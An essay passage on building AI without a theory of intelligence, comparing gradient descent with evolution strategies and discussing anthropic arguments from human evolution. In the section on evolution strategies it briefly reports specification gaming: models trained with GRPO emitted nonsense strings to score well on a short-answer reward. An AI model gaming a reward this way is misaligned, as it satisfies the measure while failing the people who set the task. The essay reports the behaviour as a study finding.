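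The argument continued under *The Reality of Emergence*, a reply to Yudkowsky on the web forum LessWrong. One participant pointed out that few people ever expected single neurons to be conscious, so saying that consciousness emerges from neurons gives most listeners only "the aura of having an explanation." Another answered that stating unsurprising facts is useful, particularly when others dispute them. Many people believe that a soul creates consciousness, and in arguments about abortion it matters whether consciousness requires a certain number of neurons. *Emergence Spirals*, a 2025 reply, accepts part of the criticism and offers more quantifiable measures of emergence.

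These replies show that the word has some content, but they are of little help to a builder. Saying that intelligence will emerge rules out planning the design by hand but leaves open every other way of making simple things interact. Channon was right to expect unplanned behaviour from his simulated organisms, but he couldn't work out from that how to set the rules for killing.

### Five ways to avoid the problem

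A year later Yudkowsky moved from the word to the plans people were making. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, recalls meeting a man who thought neural networks were wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, so it can't be what makes the networks work. He then listed five proposals he had heard for building true AI:

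1. Buy a computer that performs as many operations per second as the human brain, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait until the internet is so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Program a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer.
4. Scan a human brain in detail and duplicate its parts.
5. Collect an enormous amount of computing power and evolve an AI.

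Each of these lets people believe they can build an AI without knowing how intelligence works. Yudkowsky says they may be right. Copying the brain would eventually work, and so would evolution, although evolution might take a Moon-sized computer simulating a quintillion planets. One reader objected that evolution is faster than Yudkowsky thought, because recombining two parents' genes greatly speeds up the search. Yudkowsky replied that he had gone by how long evolution took on Earth and had not done a numerical calculation, so the Moon-sized computer should not be taken as an estimate.

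He grants that evolution would work, and much of his objection is about habits of thought. People who don't understand intelligence easily mistake their own ignorance for a fact about the subject and conclude that nobody can understand it. They then pin their hopes on a bigger computer, database or budget. He compares them to alchemists, who memorised what they could do with acids and complained about how hard it was to make the Philosopher's Stone, without realising that they lacked chemistry. Once scientists understood chemistry, the work became much easier and they had a better idea of what was possible.

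He also draws an analogy with flight. Someone who knows only that birds fly can't tell which features of a bird to copy. An engineer who understands lift can see how something could fly without being much like a bird.

Yudkowsky tests a proposal by asking whether its author can explain, step by step, how its cognitive operations lead to intelligence. He says that advocates of neural networks had criticised rule-based AI for years without asking this question, because they couldn't have answered it either. Clune's AI-generating algorithms would also fail the test, since they are meant to make such an explanation unnecessary.

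Researchers can pass the test without knowing what each part of the finished system does. When a reader told Yudkowsky that working researchers had mostly outgrown the attitudes he described, he agreed that much of the field had moved on. He praised statistical learning in particular, because its practitioners can often say in the abstract what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits.

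### Whether there is a theory to find

The case for understanding intelligence first depends on intelligence being compact enough to understand. In a comment on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, one reader argued that some systems are just a mass of details, which people can master only by learning them all. The reader added that anyone counting on future insights should ask how many the problem needs and how often they come, and that the record of AI did not look encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people will reach them in a reasonable time.

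He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, later gave reasons to think that they exist. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, first points out that people who declare things beyond explanation have a poor record. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin still believed that life required a vital principle beyond physics and chemistry. Their better argument is that intelligence shows a regular pattern. Bees are specialised for building hives and can't build dams, but humans designed nuclear reactors with much the same brains their ancestors used to chip handaxes. If each skill needed its own specially evolved piece of brain, there might be no general principle to discover, but designing reactors didn't require one.

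Yudkowsky and Soares add that some of the theory already exists. Scientists prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, and information theory can define "simpler" exactly. They also cite the chess computer Deep Blue as a superhuman system that people understand completely, because programmers wrote its code by hand and can inspect what each part does.

All this makes it plausible that a theory of intelligence is possible, though Deep Blue is the weakest part of the argument because it could only play chess. None of it shows that people would find the theory before they found another route. Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, says that the early field tried to develop a working theory of cognition and failed.

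### What deep learning refuted

*Deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers by gradient descent, was the route that worked. It most resembles the big computer running neural networks on Yudkowsky's list, which was not one of the two proposals he said would eventually work. He didn't say it would fail, and his list leaves out training on huge amounts of data, which turned out to matter. Still, someone who read his essay in 2008 would probably not have expected neural networks to get very far.

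The history of flight also fits his argument less well than he suggests. The Montgolfier brothers built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke, rather than heat, made it rise. They had seen cloth float above a fire, and they could try things out and watch what happened. People often build things this way with a wrong theory, as long as they can tell success from failure. Gradient descent likewise needs a measure of error, but not an explanation of how the network reduces it.

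Even the pioneers of the method did not foresee where it would succeed. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun recalls working for at least ten years on systems that learn by predicting what comes next in a video, which he hoped would come to understand the physical world. He was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, while video proved much harder. LeCun shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, so his surprise shows that someone can know a great deal about building these systems without being able to say what they will be good at.

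MIRI's position now reflects this history. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don't even understand intelligence?*, another part of the book's supplement, argues that progress so far hasn't required much understanding. People have got a long way with gradient descent, and natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Understanding may or may not help in practice, but the idea that we need it to produce intelligence "doesn't hold water." Yudkowsky had already allowed in 2008 that evolution could produce intelligence without understanding, given an enormous computer. The supplement no longer treats building AI without understanding as a remote possibility, because AI companies are working this way.

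Builders may still need some understanding of what they are building. Soares writes that modern AI engineering is just a matter of building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data. A reader of *AI as a science* objected that he treats building these networks and understanding minds as unrelated, as though parameters, computing power and data were commodities whose details didn't matter. LeCun's current work supports the objection. He argues that a system can't usefully predict every pixel of a video, because the input lacks too many of the details and there is no tractable way to assign probabilities to all the possible next frames. He therefore designs networks that discard the unpredictable details and predict only a summary of what happens next. He may be wrong about what this will achieve, but he is using a partial theory to decide what to build, as Hillis's physicists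 did. Deep learning has refuted the claim that capable AI requires a theory of intelligence, but its builders had a good deal of theory about learning, and its success doesn't show that they could have managed without it.

### Predicting what the system will do

People disagree about whether anyone understands neural networks, partly because they mean different things by "understand". The blogger kripken (2026) contrasts two positions. Many scientists say that nobody understands how language models work, even as the models have become more capable and more widely deployed. Olivia Guest and two colleagues call this mysticism in a recent preprint. They argue that we know the mechanistic structure of artificial neural networks because we designed and built them, and that we know what they are for.

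Guest and her colleagues are right about the parts that people chose, but training determined the weights. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that knowing a language model's architecture doesn't explain what its individual weights do. The same behaviour may arise in many places in the network for different reasons. An engineer can therefore know how to rebuild the model without being able to predict how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

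When an admirer of neural networks said that intelligence was too difficult to understand, Yudkowsky replied that even if he could build an AI without understanding it, he "wouldn't be able to predict any kind of positive outcome from it." The success of deep learning has not refuted this, because a network's good results on the examples and tests that people gave it don't establish what it will do elsewhere.

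The claim has limits, because people often predict behaviour without knowing the mechanism behind it, as Turing expected the teacher of his child machine to do. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves remark that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain. She can do so because she has known you for years, in the kinds of situation that recur.

Their example of a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels turn at different speeds, shows why it helps to understand a mechanism. Someone who knows how the gears mesh can predict precisely how they will turn, and also knows when that prediction will become unreliable, for instance when the teeth have worn down and begin to slip. A driver who has only watched the car run well for years would not know when to expect such a failure.

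People could evolve an intelligence without knowing how it worked, because they would select it for its performance or for its survival in a simulated world. Hillis could accept this lack of understanding in his sorting programs because it is easy to check whether a list of numbers is in order. There is no comparable check on everything a mind might do, and Yudkowsky has argued separately that evolution does not reliably preserve the goal it selects for. He and Soares think a mature science of intelligence could eventually let people build such minds safely, but that nobody today is close to having such a science.

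## The case for gradient descent over selection

Nobody has a science of intelligence, but researchers have built capable systems by training networks with gradient descent. The case for this approach is that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually outperform hand-planned design, and that gradient descent learns far more from each trial than blind variation does.

The best-known argument for the first step is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Alberta, observed that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs because it helps in the short term. In the long run, he argued, the only thing that matters is using computation. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by relying on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to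 capture how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistics and computation gradually displaced hand-written knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson* presents deep learning as the latest step in that direction, since it relies even less on human knowledge and uses more computation and data. Sutton accepted that building in knowledge and using computation need not conflict, but he argued that work on one takes time away from the other, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale up.

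Sutton's lesson that computation is better than planning supports evolution as much as it supports gradient descent. In his notes on Sutton's essay, Michael Nielsen names search and learning as the methods that keep succeeding, and an evolutionary algorithm is a form of search. Clune used the same lesson to support his AI-generating algorithms.

The second step therefore needs its own evidence, and today's systems provide some. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues write in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) that gradient-based algorithms train the state-of-the-art language models. In their tests, a gradient method beat an evolution strategy in seven of eight comparisons. Still, gradient methods could dominate partly because companies have put more effort into them, so it helps to compare what information each method can get from a trial.

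### How much one trial teaches

A genetic algorithm learns a single number from each candidate. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* discusses an old argument about how this limits evolution. If two parents have sixteen children and only two survive, selection has picked one child in eight. That choice takes three yes-or-no answers, so selection supplies at most three bits per generation.

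The physicist David MacKay showed in his 2003 textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, how much the rate of progress depends on recombination. His model is a longer version of Mitchell's problem of counting ones. A genome has *G* bits, each with a correct value, and its score is the number of correct bits. In every generation the population produces twice as many children as it can keep, and the higher-scoring half survives.

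Without recombination, children differ from their parents only by mutation. If three quarters of a genome's bits are correct, random flips spoil three correct bits for every wrong one they fix. More mutation gives selection more variety but also lowers average fitness. MacKay found that even with the best mutation rate, a population gains only about one correct bit per generation, however long the genome is.

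With recombination, each of a child's bits comes from one parent or the other at random. This creates variety without lowering the average score. Random genomes of 10,000 bits have an average score of 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 bits in the first generation. The spread grows with the square root of the genome length *G*, and so does the rate of progress. Getting nearly all the bits right takes thousands of generations without recombination and hundreds with it.

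These figures depend on generous assumptions: that every bit contributes equally and independently, that bits from the two parents mix freely, and that the population is large enough to keep correct values from disappearing by chance. If the value of one bit depends on many others, recombination can break up good combinations, and the advantage may vanish.

MacKay's model also predicts how long a genome selection can maintain against mutation. For a mutation rate *m* per bit, the limit is about 1/*m* without recombination and 1/*m*<sup>2</sup> with it. Yudkowsky had argued for a much tighter limit, but he reported in an addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that his own simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match his argument. He also reported that when the programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation, the amount of information scaled as 1/*m*<sup>2</sup>.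 This agrees with MacKay's model and lends some support to the reader who told Yudkowsky that recombination makes evolution faster than he thought.

A gradient supplies much more information than selection does. If the bits in MacKay's problem could vary smoothly, one gradient would show which way to move all 10,000 of them. For a network with seven billion parameters, one backward pass produces seven billion slopes and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. The advantage is smaller than seven billion to one, because the slopes hold only for small steps and depend on which examples are in the batch. A gradient also doesn't reveal a higher peak across a valley, though neither does a small mutation.

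### Finding a slope by trial and error

An evolution strategy estimates a useful direction from scores alone. It copies a network *N* times, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy and scores the results. It then moves the original towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt. In the form used by Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, one step is

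θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + (α/*N*) × (*Z*<sub>1</sub>ε<sub>1</sub> + *Z*<sub>2</sub>ε<sub>2</sub> + … + *Z<sub>N</sub>*ε<sub>*N*</sub>)

Here θ is the list of the network's parameters, and ε<sub>*i*</sub> is the noise for copy *i*, an equally long list of numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Copy *i* has the parameters θ + σε<sub>*i*</sub>, so σ determines how much the copies differ from the original. *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the copy's score minus the average score of all the copies, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so it is positive for copies that did better than average and negative for those that did worse. The step size α determines how far the original moves.

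Suppose a model has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and its score is 10*x*, so *y* has no effect. It starts at (2, 5) with a score of 20. Let *N* = 4, σ = 0.1 and α = 0.1.

| Copy | Noise ε | Parameters tried | Score | *Z* | *Z* × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.4, 1.0) | (2.14, 5.10) | 21.4 | 1.4 | (1.96, 1.40) |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.6) | (2.02, 4.94) | 20.2 | 0.2 | (0.04, −0.12) |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.4) | (1.98, 5.04) | 19.8 | −0.2 | (0.04, −0.08) |
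| 4 | (−1.4, 0.0) | (1.86, 5.00) | 18.6 | −1.4 | (1.96, 0.00) |

The last column averages (1.00, 0.30). Multiplying by α gives a step of (0.10, 0.03), which moves the model to (2.10, 5.03) and raises its score to 21. The worst copy contributed as much to the change in *x* as the best one, because the step also moves the model away from changes that scored badly.

The change in *y* comes from the random draw. A true gradient would have left *y* unchanged, since its slope is zero. This is harmless with a single irrelevant parameter, but a network has a huge number of directions that don't affect the score, and the step moves a little at random in all of them. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of these movements for a score that changes linearly. The expected movement along the gradient is α, whatever the number of parameters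 *d*, while the typical movement in directions that don't affect the score is α√((*d* − 1)/*N*).

For seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the useless movement is about 15,000 times as large as the useful movement. Making them equal would take about seven billion copies per step. Qiu and colleagues also cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and others, which found that the difficulty of searching over parameters grows with the square of their number. So researchers had good reason to expect evolution strategies not to work on large language models.

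### Evolution strategies on language models

The method had already done well on small networks. In 2017 Tim Salimans and four colleagues at OpenAI used it to train networks for Atari games and simulated control tasks, with results comparable to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. It needed more experience than reinforcement learning but was easy to spread over many machines, which only had to exchange scores. Later papers give different figures for the population size. Qiu and colleagues give 10,000, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440. Follow-up work stayed with networks of a few million parameters.

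Qiu and his colleagues then used populations of only 30 to adjust every parameter of seven existing language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, in which a model must reach a target by combining given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

They compared their results with two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to a question, compares each answer's score with the group average, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. Every word in an answer gets the same credit or blame. GRPO therefore depends on scores too, and lacks much of the advantage gradient descent has when the correct next word is known.

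The evolution strategy did best on all seven models. It raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO. It raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while GRPO reached at most 0.5 per cent. In most cases, the evolution strategy matched the reinforcement learning methods with less than a fifth as many sample evaluations.

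In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless training also penalised them for drifting from the original model. This is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its author intended. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not do this in any of eight runs, four at each of two settings, but one task is weak evidence for a general advantage.

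Abdi and colleagues, at Berkeley, used Qiu's code on two small models and got a different ranking. The two papers share both models and the Countdown task, so their accuracies, in per cent, can stand side by side:

| Model | Paper | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 53.0 |
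| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6 | 15.2 |

GRPO's results differ the most between the papers. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in its implementation, its settings or the evaluation may explain this. Much of the evolution strategy's original lead may therefore have come from a weak baseline. They describe the evolution strategy as within three to four points of GRPO, which is about right for most of their comparisons, but the gap for Llama on Countdown is 22 points.

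They also found that the evolution strategy damaged skills the model already had. When they used it to train the Qwen model on Countdown, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, eventually fell by about 10 per cent from its peak, and it kept falling after Countdown performance had levelled off. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, and they blamed this drift for the forgetting.

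In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Ba, Zheng and colleagues dispute that explanation. They found that a small set of the larger parameter changes produced the gains, while most of the movement had little effect. With suitable training settings, the models largely kept their other skills. They think models in earlier studies forgot skills because they had overfitted small training sets. This is plausible, since Abdi and colleagues trained on 200 examples per task.

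Ba and colleagues also compared the two methods using equal amounts of computation. GRPO improved models more when they had one try at each question, but the evolution strategy did better when they had 16 or 32 tries and only one had to succeed. After training on school mathematics, GRPO left models worse than they had started in 15 of 18 comparisons on both of these measures.

They attribute the difference to variety in the population. Suppose one copy always answers a question correctly and another never does. One try from each always produces a correct answer, whereas two tries from a model that is right half the time produce one only 75 per cent of the time. But training ends with a single model, and their proof that this model inherits the benefit requires extra conditions.

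### Making a million copies affordable

Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL to reduce the computation that large populations require. Normally, each copy of the network needs its own random number for every parameter. EGGROLL instead builds the noise for a weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. In the simplest version, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 17 million. The copies can also share most of the calculation. EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for networks with billions of parameters and large populations.

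The thin matrices restrict each copy's noise, but they do not restrict the sum over many copies in the same way. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that for a matrix of this size the shortcut adds only 0.098 per cent to the variance of the estimated gradient, which is already large with the ordinary method. They also constructed a case in which the shortcut pushes a model away from the best solution, though this can't happen if the score is a quadratic function of the parameters. Their improved version needs one evaluation per random direction instead of two. Given equal time, it beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters and was not significantly worse in the other three.

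Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on RWKV-7, a family of language models that needs little memory per answer. In the same time on one processor, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35 per cent on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO, because it didn't need memory for backpropagation. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model from 13 to 30 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 one. The methods were not compared at that size because GRPO would not fit in memory.

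### Why thirty copies can be enough

Qiu and colleagues suggest that language models have a low *intrinsic dimension*, meaning that they can learn a new task by changing along relatively few directions. They also suggest that averaging over noisy copies of a model smooths out a jagged reward landscape. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy et al., 2026) reviews this work and mentions the related finding that the landscape curves in only a few dimensions during fine-tuning.

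Dailey and colleagues, who include Qiu, turn the idea about curvature into a calculation. Leaving out errors in measuring the score and some smaller effects of curvature, the expected improvement from one step is roughly

α‖*g*‖ − (α<sup>2</sup>/2*N*) × tr(*Q*)

where ‖*g*‖ is the steepness of the gradient and tr(*Q*) is the total downward curvature over all directions. The first term is the gain from moving the right way, and it doesn't depend on the number of copies. The second is the cost of the random movement. If most directions are nearly flat, wandering along them costs little. More copies help only until this cost is small, and with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning small Sudoku puzzles, the benefit levelled off at about 30.

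In their experiments, all 30 copies scored worse than the original for much of training, yet the original kept improving. In a space with so many dimensions, all the random changes have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. The remaining differences between the scores show which directions are better. Smaller changes sometimes produced copies that beat the original, but learning was slower because measurement noise hid the differences between them.

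This is very different from Darwin's mechanism, because no copy survives or has offspring. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best copy's direction, scaled down to a safe distance, the model improved more slowly than with the weighted average. They call the process a new kind of optimisation, different from gradient descent, but in their own calculation the useful part of a step is its movement along the gradient. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that when the noise is small enough, the expected update approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows. The success of evolution strategies is therefore better evidence that scores can substitute for an exact gradient than that selection has a separate advantage.

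### Starting from nothing

All the language models that learned Countdown and school mathematics in these experiments had first been trained on huge amounts of text by gradient descent. Evolution strategies then adjusted abilities that gradient descent had largely produced, in a fitness landscape it had largely shaped. Ba and colleagues found that larger pretrained models need smaller populations, which fits the idea that pretraining is much of the reason small populations are enough. It can't be the whole explanation, because Dailey and colleagues also trained a randomly initialised network with 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits using a population of only 16 copies.

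Sarkar and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to train a language model from scratch by evolution, though it was small. They used EGGROLL to train a six-layer network that predicts text one character at a time and stores its weights as eight-bit integers. With a population of 1,048,576, it reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width reached 3.58 when they trained it by gradient descent with the same batch size.

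The evolved network used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline, though the two networks were of different kinds and the baseline used a plain form of gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues suggest the method could be useful where data is scarce and computation is plentiful. The result shows that an evolution strategy can start from random weights, but not whether the amount of computation would be practical for a model thousands of times larger.

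### Where there is no gradient

Gradient methods can work even when the score itself has no slope. GRPO can train a network on exam marks, for example, because the probability of each answer has a slope with respect to the network's weights, even though the mark doesn't. Engineers can also replace an abrupt step in a system with a smooth approximation. When neither approach works, the only option is selection or some other form of trial and error. An engineer might, for example, be able to measure a device's performance but not calculate how a design change would affect it.

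Sarkar and colleagues chose integer weights for their small language model because their method could train it without gradients. They propose using the same method for networks that call separate programs for memory or calculation. They also cite an earlier experiment by co-author Jakob Foerster with a network made only of linear operations. In exact arithmetic, a stack of linear operations can compute only what a single one can. But computers round numbers, and an evolution strategy found ways to use the rounding errors to compute nonlinear functions. Ordinary backpropagation would have missed this use of rounding errors because its formulas assume exact arithmetic.

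## What the evolution of human intelligence proves about machines

Clune wants to evolve AI and Yudkowsky thinks such plans avoid the real problem, but both accept that evolution can produce intelligence, because it already has. Yudkowsky adds that repeating the process might take a computer the size of the Moon. Other writers have tried to draw a stronger conclusion, arguing that if a blind process produced intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too, and before very long.

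### The argument in its simple form

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, looked for animals whose intelligence had evolved separately from ours. He describes a film in which an octopus, after many failed attempts to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl, wraps three tentacles round the bowl and one round the cork, and pulls. Crows can judge the size of groups of up to about seven without counting, compared with three or four for people. Elephants wearing bells have learned to stuff them with mud before stealing bananas at night. Octopuses and people both descend from something like a hydra, with only a primitive net of nerves, so much of this intelligence must have evolved more than once. Moravec concluded that intelligence is easier to construct than people sometimes assume.

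Moravec also stated the general principle that anything we find in nature can't be impossibly difficult to design, because we shouldn't expect nature to contain a device too difficult for our technology to build. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Moravec thought AI lacked fast computers, much as early aircraft had lacked powerful engines. He estimated that the machines of his day were up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He thought electronics could close this gap in ten years and hoped for human equivalence perhaps by the next decade.

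An earlier paper by Moravec drew a sceptical reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), probably by the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The reply argued that there was no guarantee current ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers would probably be sufficient if programmed well enough. Moravec's forecast proved far too optimistic, although computers kept improving. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that their capacity to handle information had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems during our evolution. Neither the reply nor the failed forecast affects his claim that machine intelligence is possible.

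The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without a miracle. The second is that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) suggests reading "before long" as "within centuries", although Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100. He also thought the main bottleneck was software, which puts him closer to Moravec's critic than to Moravec.

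### Two arguments in one

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that this reasoning covers two proposals. Engineers might copy evolution's method, or they might take its success as a sign that the problem isn't very difficult and solve it in some other way.

The *argument from problem difficulty* goes like this:

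1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then it is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce it.
3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest with the claim that we will soon be able to run genetic algorithms fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that went into our evolution. According to the argument, running them would then give results comparable to evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

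The claim about engineers seems plausible because people can plan and use theories. In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, nuclear fission and supersonic flight as relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for us. He therefore treats the difficulty evolution faced as an upper bound on the difficulty we face. But evolution had huge populations and billions of years, so the bound holds only if intelligent search makes up for smaller populations and less time.

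Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evolutionary argument cannot itself justify confidence in engineers. Someone who already has enough confidence in them hardly needs the argument, since good enough engineers could solve even problems that evolution could not. The systems that engineers have since trained by gradient descent are independent evidence of what engineers can do, and they bear on the argument's conclusion more directly than the history of life does.

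Both arguments also rely on the inference that because evolution produced human intelligence, it was not hard for evolution to produce. This inference is much weaker than it looks.

### Why every evolved observer sees success

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In *Non-hard Intelligence*, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life.

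In either case, a civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution succeeded, because planets where it failed have nobody to look. This bias is called an *observation selection effect*. *Observer selection effects* lists some lucky circumstances that our past may include, such as a stabilising moon, a giant planet that deflects comets and a very unlikely chemical coincidence that produced cells. Every intelligent species would find such coincidences in its past, however rare they were.

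Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which also evolved on Earth. An engineer can sensibly infer from this that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would probably be living on a planet without it. The same inference doesn't work for intelligence, because we could not be living on a planet without it, however hard it was to evolve. The fact that both evolved here therefore doesn't show that they are about equally difficult.

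The same bias affects estimates of how much searching evolution had to do. Eric Baum estimated in a 2004 book that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have lived on Earth, and argued that this was too few for evolution to have produced us by brute force. Shulman and Bostrom note that he counted only one planet. If evolution has been running on a vast number of planets, the search that produced the first observers may have been far larger than the one on Earth.

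### How to reason from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect, and the two leading approaches give opposite answers. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you should reason as though you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

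Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You know this and discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

With SSA alone, you start with even odds. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Learning your room number therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101, or about 99 per cent. With SIA, you start by thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it would have created a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number then brings the odds back to even.

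Suppose there are a million planets with life, and intelligence evolves on either one in ten of them or one in a million. Suppose also that the two rates seem equally likely before we consider our own existence. The first rate gives 100,000 civilisations and the second gives about one.

| Way of reasoning | Comparison | Odds that intelligence is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Earth is a random planet with life | a chance of 1 in 10 against 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 to 1 |
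| SSA, with civilisations as the reference class | all of them find that they evolved, in both cases | 1 to 1 |
| SIA | 100,000 civilisations against 1 | 100,000 to 1 |

SIA thus restores the answer people give before hearing of observation selection effects. An analogy from Shulman makes SIA look reasonable. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. But it isn't obvious that the analogy holds, because someone listed in the directory exists whether or not the phone rings, and nobody was listed anywhere before coming into existence.

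SIA also has consequences that are hard to accept. With the original figure of one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, it makes Non-hard Intelligence 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as before. Even if biologists found evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. Under SIA, anyone who gives any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

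SIA counts only observers who see what we see, so it doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable. We see a planet on which intelligence took 4.5 billion years to evolve and a sky with no sign of anyone else. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few observers would see these things. Advanced civilisations might also run simulations containing enormous numbers of observers like us. Once there are enough civilisations to claim most of the resources suitable for computing, adding more would barely increase the number of simulated observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not as rare as in Hard Intelligence.

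Under SSA, our existence alone does not settle the question. The answer also depends on the details of Earth's history and on the choice of reference class. In the coin toss, if the class includes only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms, their room number gives them no evidence about how the coin landed.

### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Observers must find that intelligence evolved at least once among their ancestors, but they need not find that it evolved twice. The selection effect therefore doesn't explain away evidence from *convergent evolution*, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages.

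The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature, also ancestral to earthworms, with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large central nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are also intelligent, and their lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving these levels of intelligence from the wormlike ancestor's nervous system can't have been exceedingly hard.

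That removes many of the ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve, but the earliest and latest steps may still have been hard. All these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, so an unlikely step may have already happened in their wormlike common ancestor. Eyes, for example, have evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use opsins, proteins that the common ancestor already had. Similarly, some obscure feature of early nervous systems might have made large, clever brains possible.

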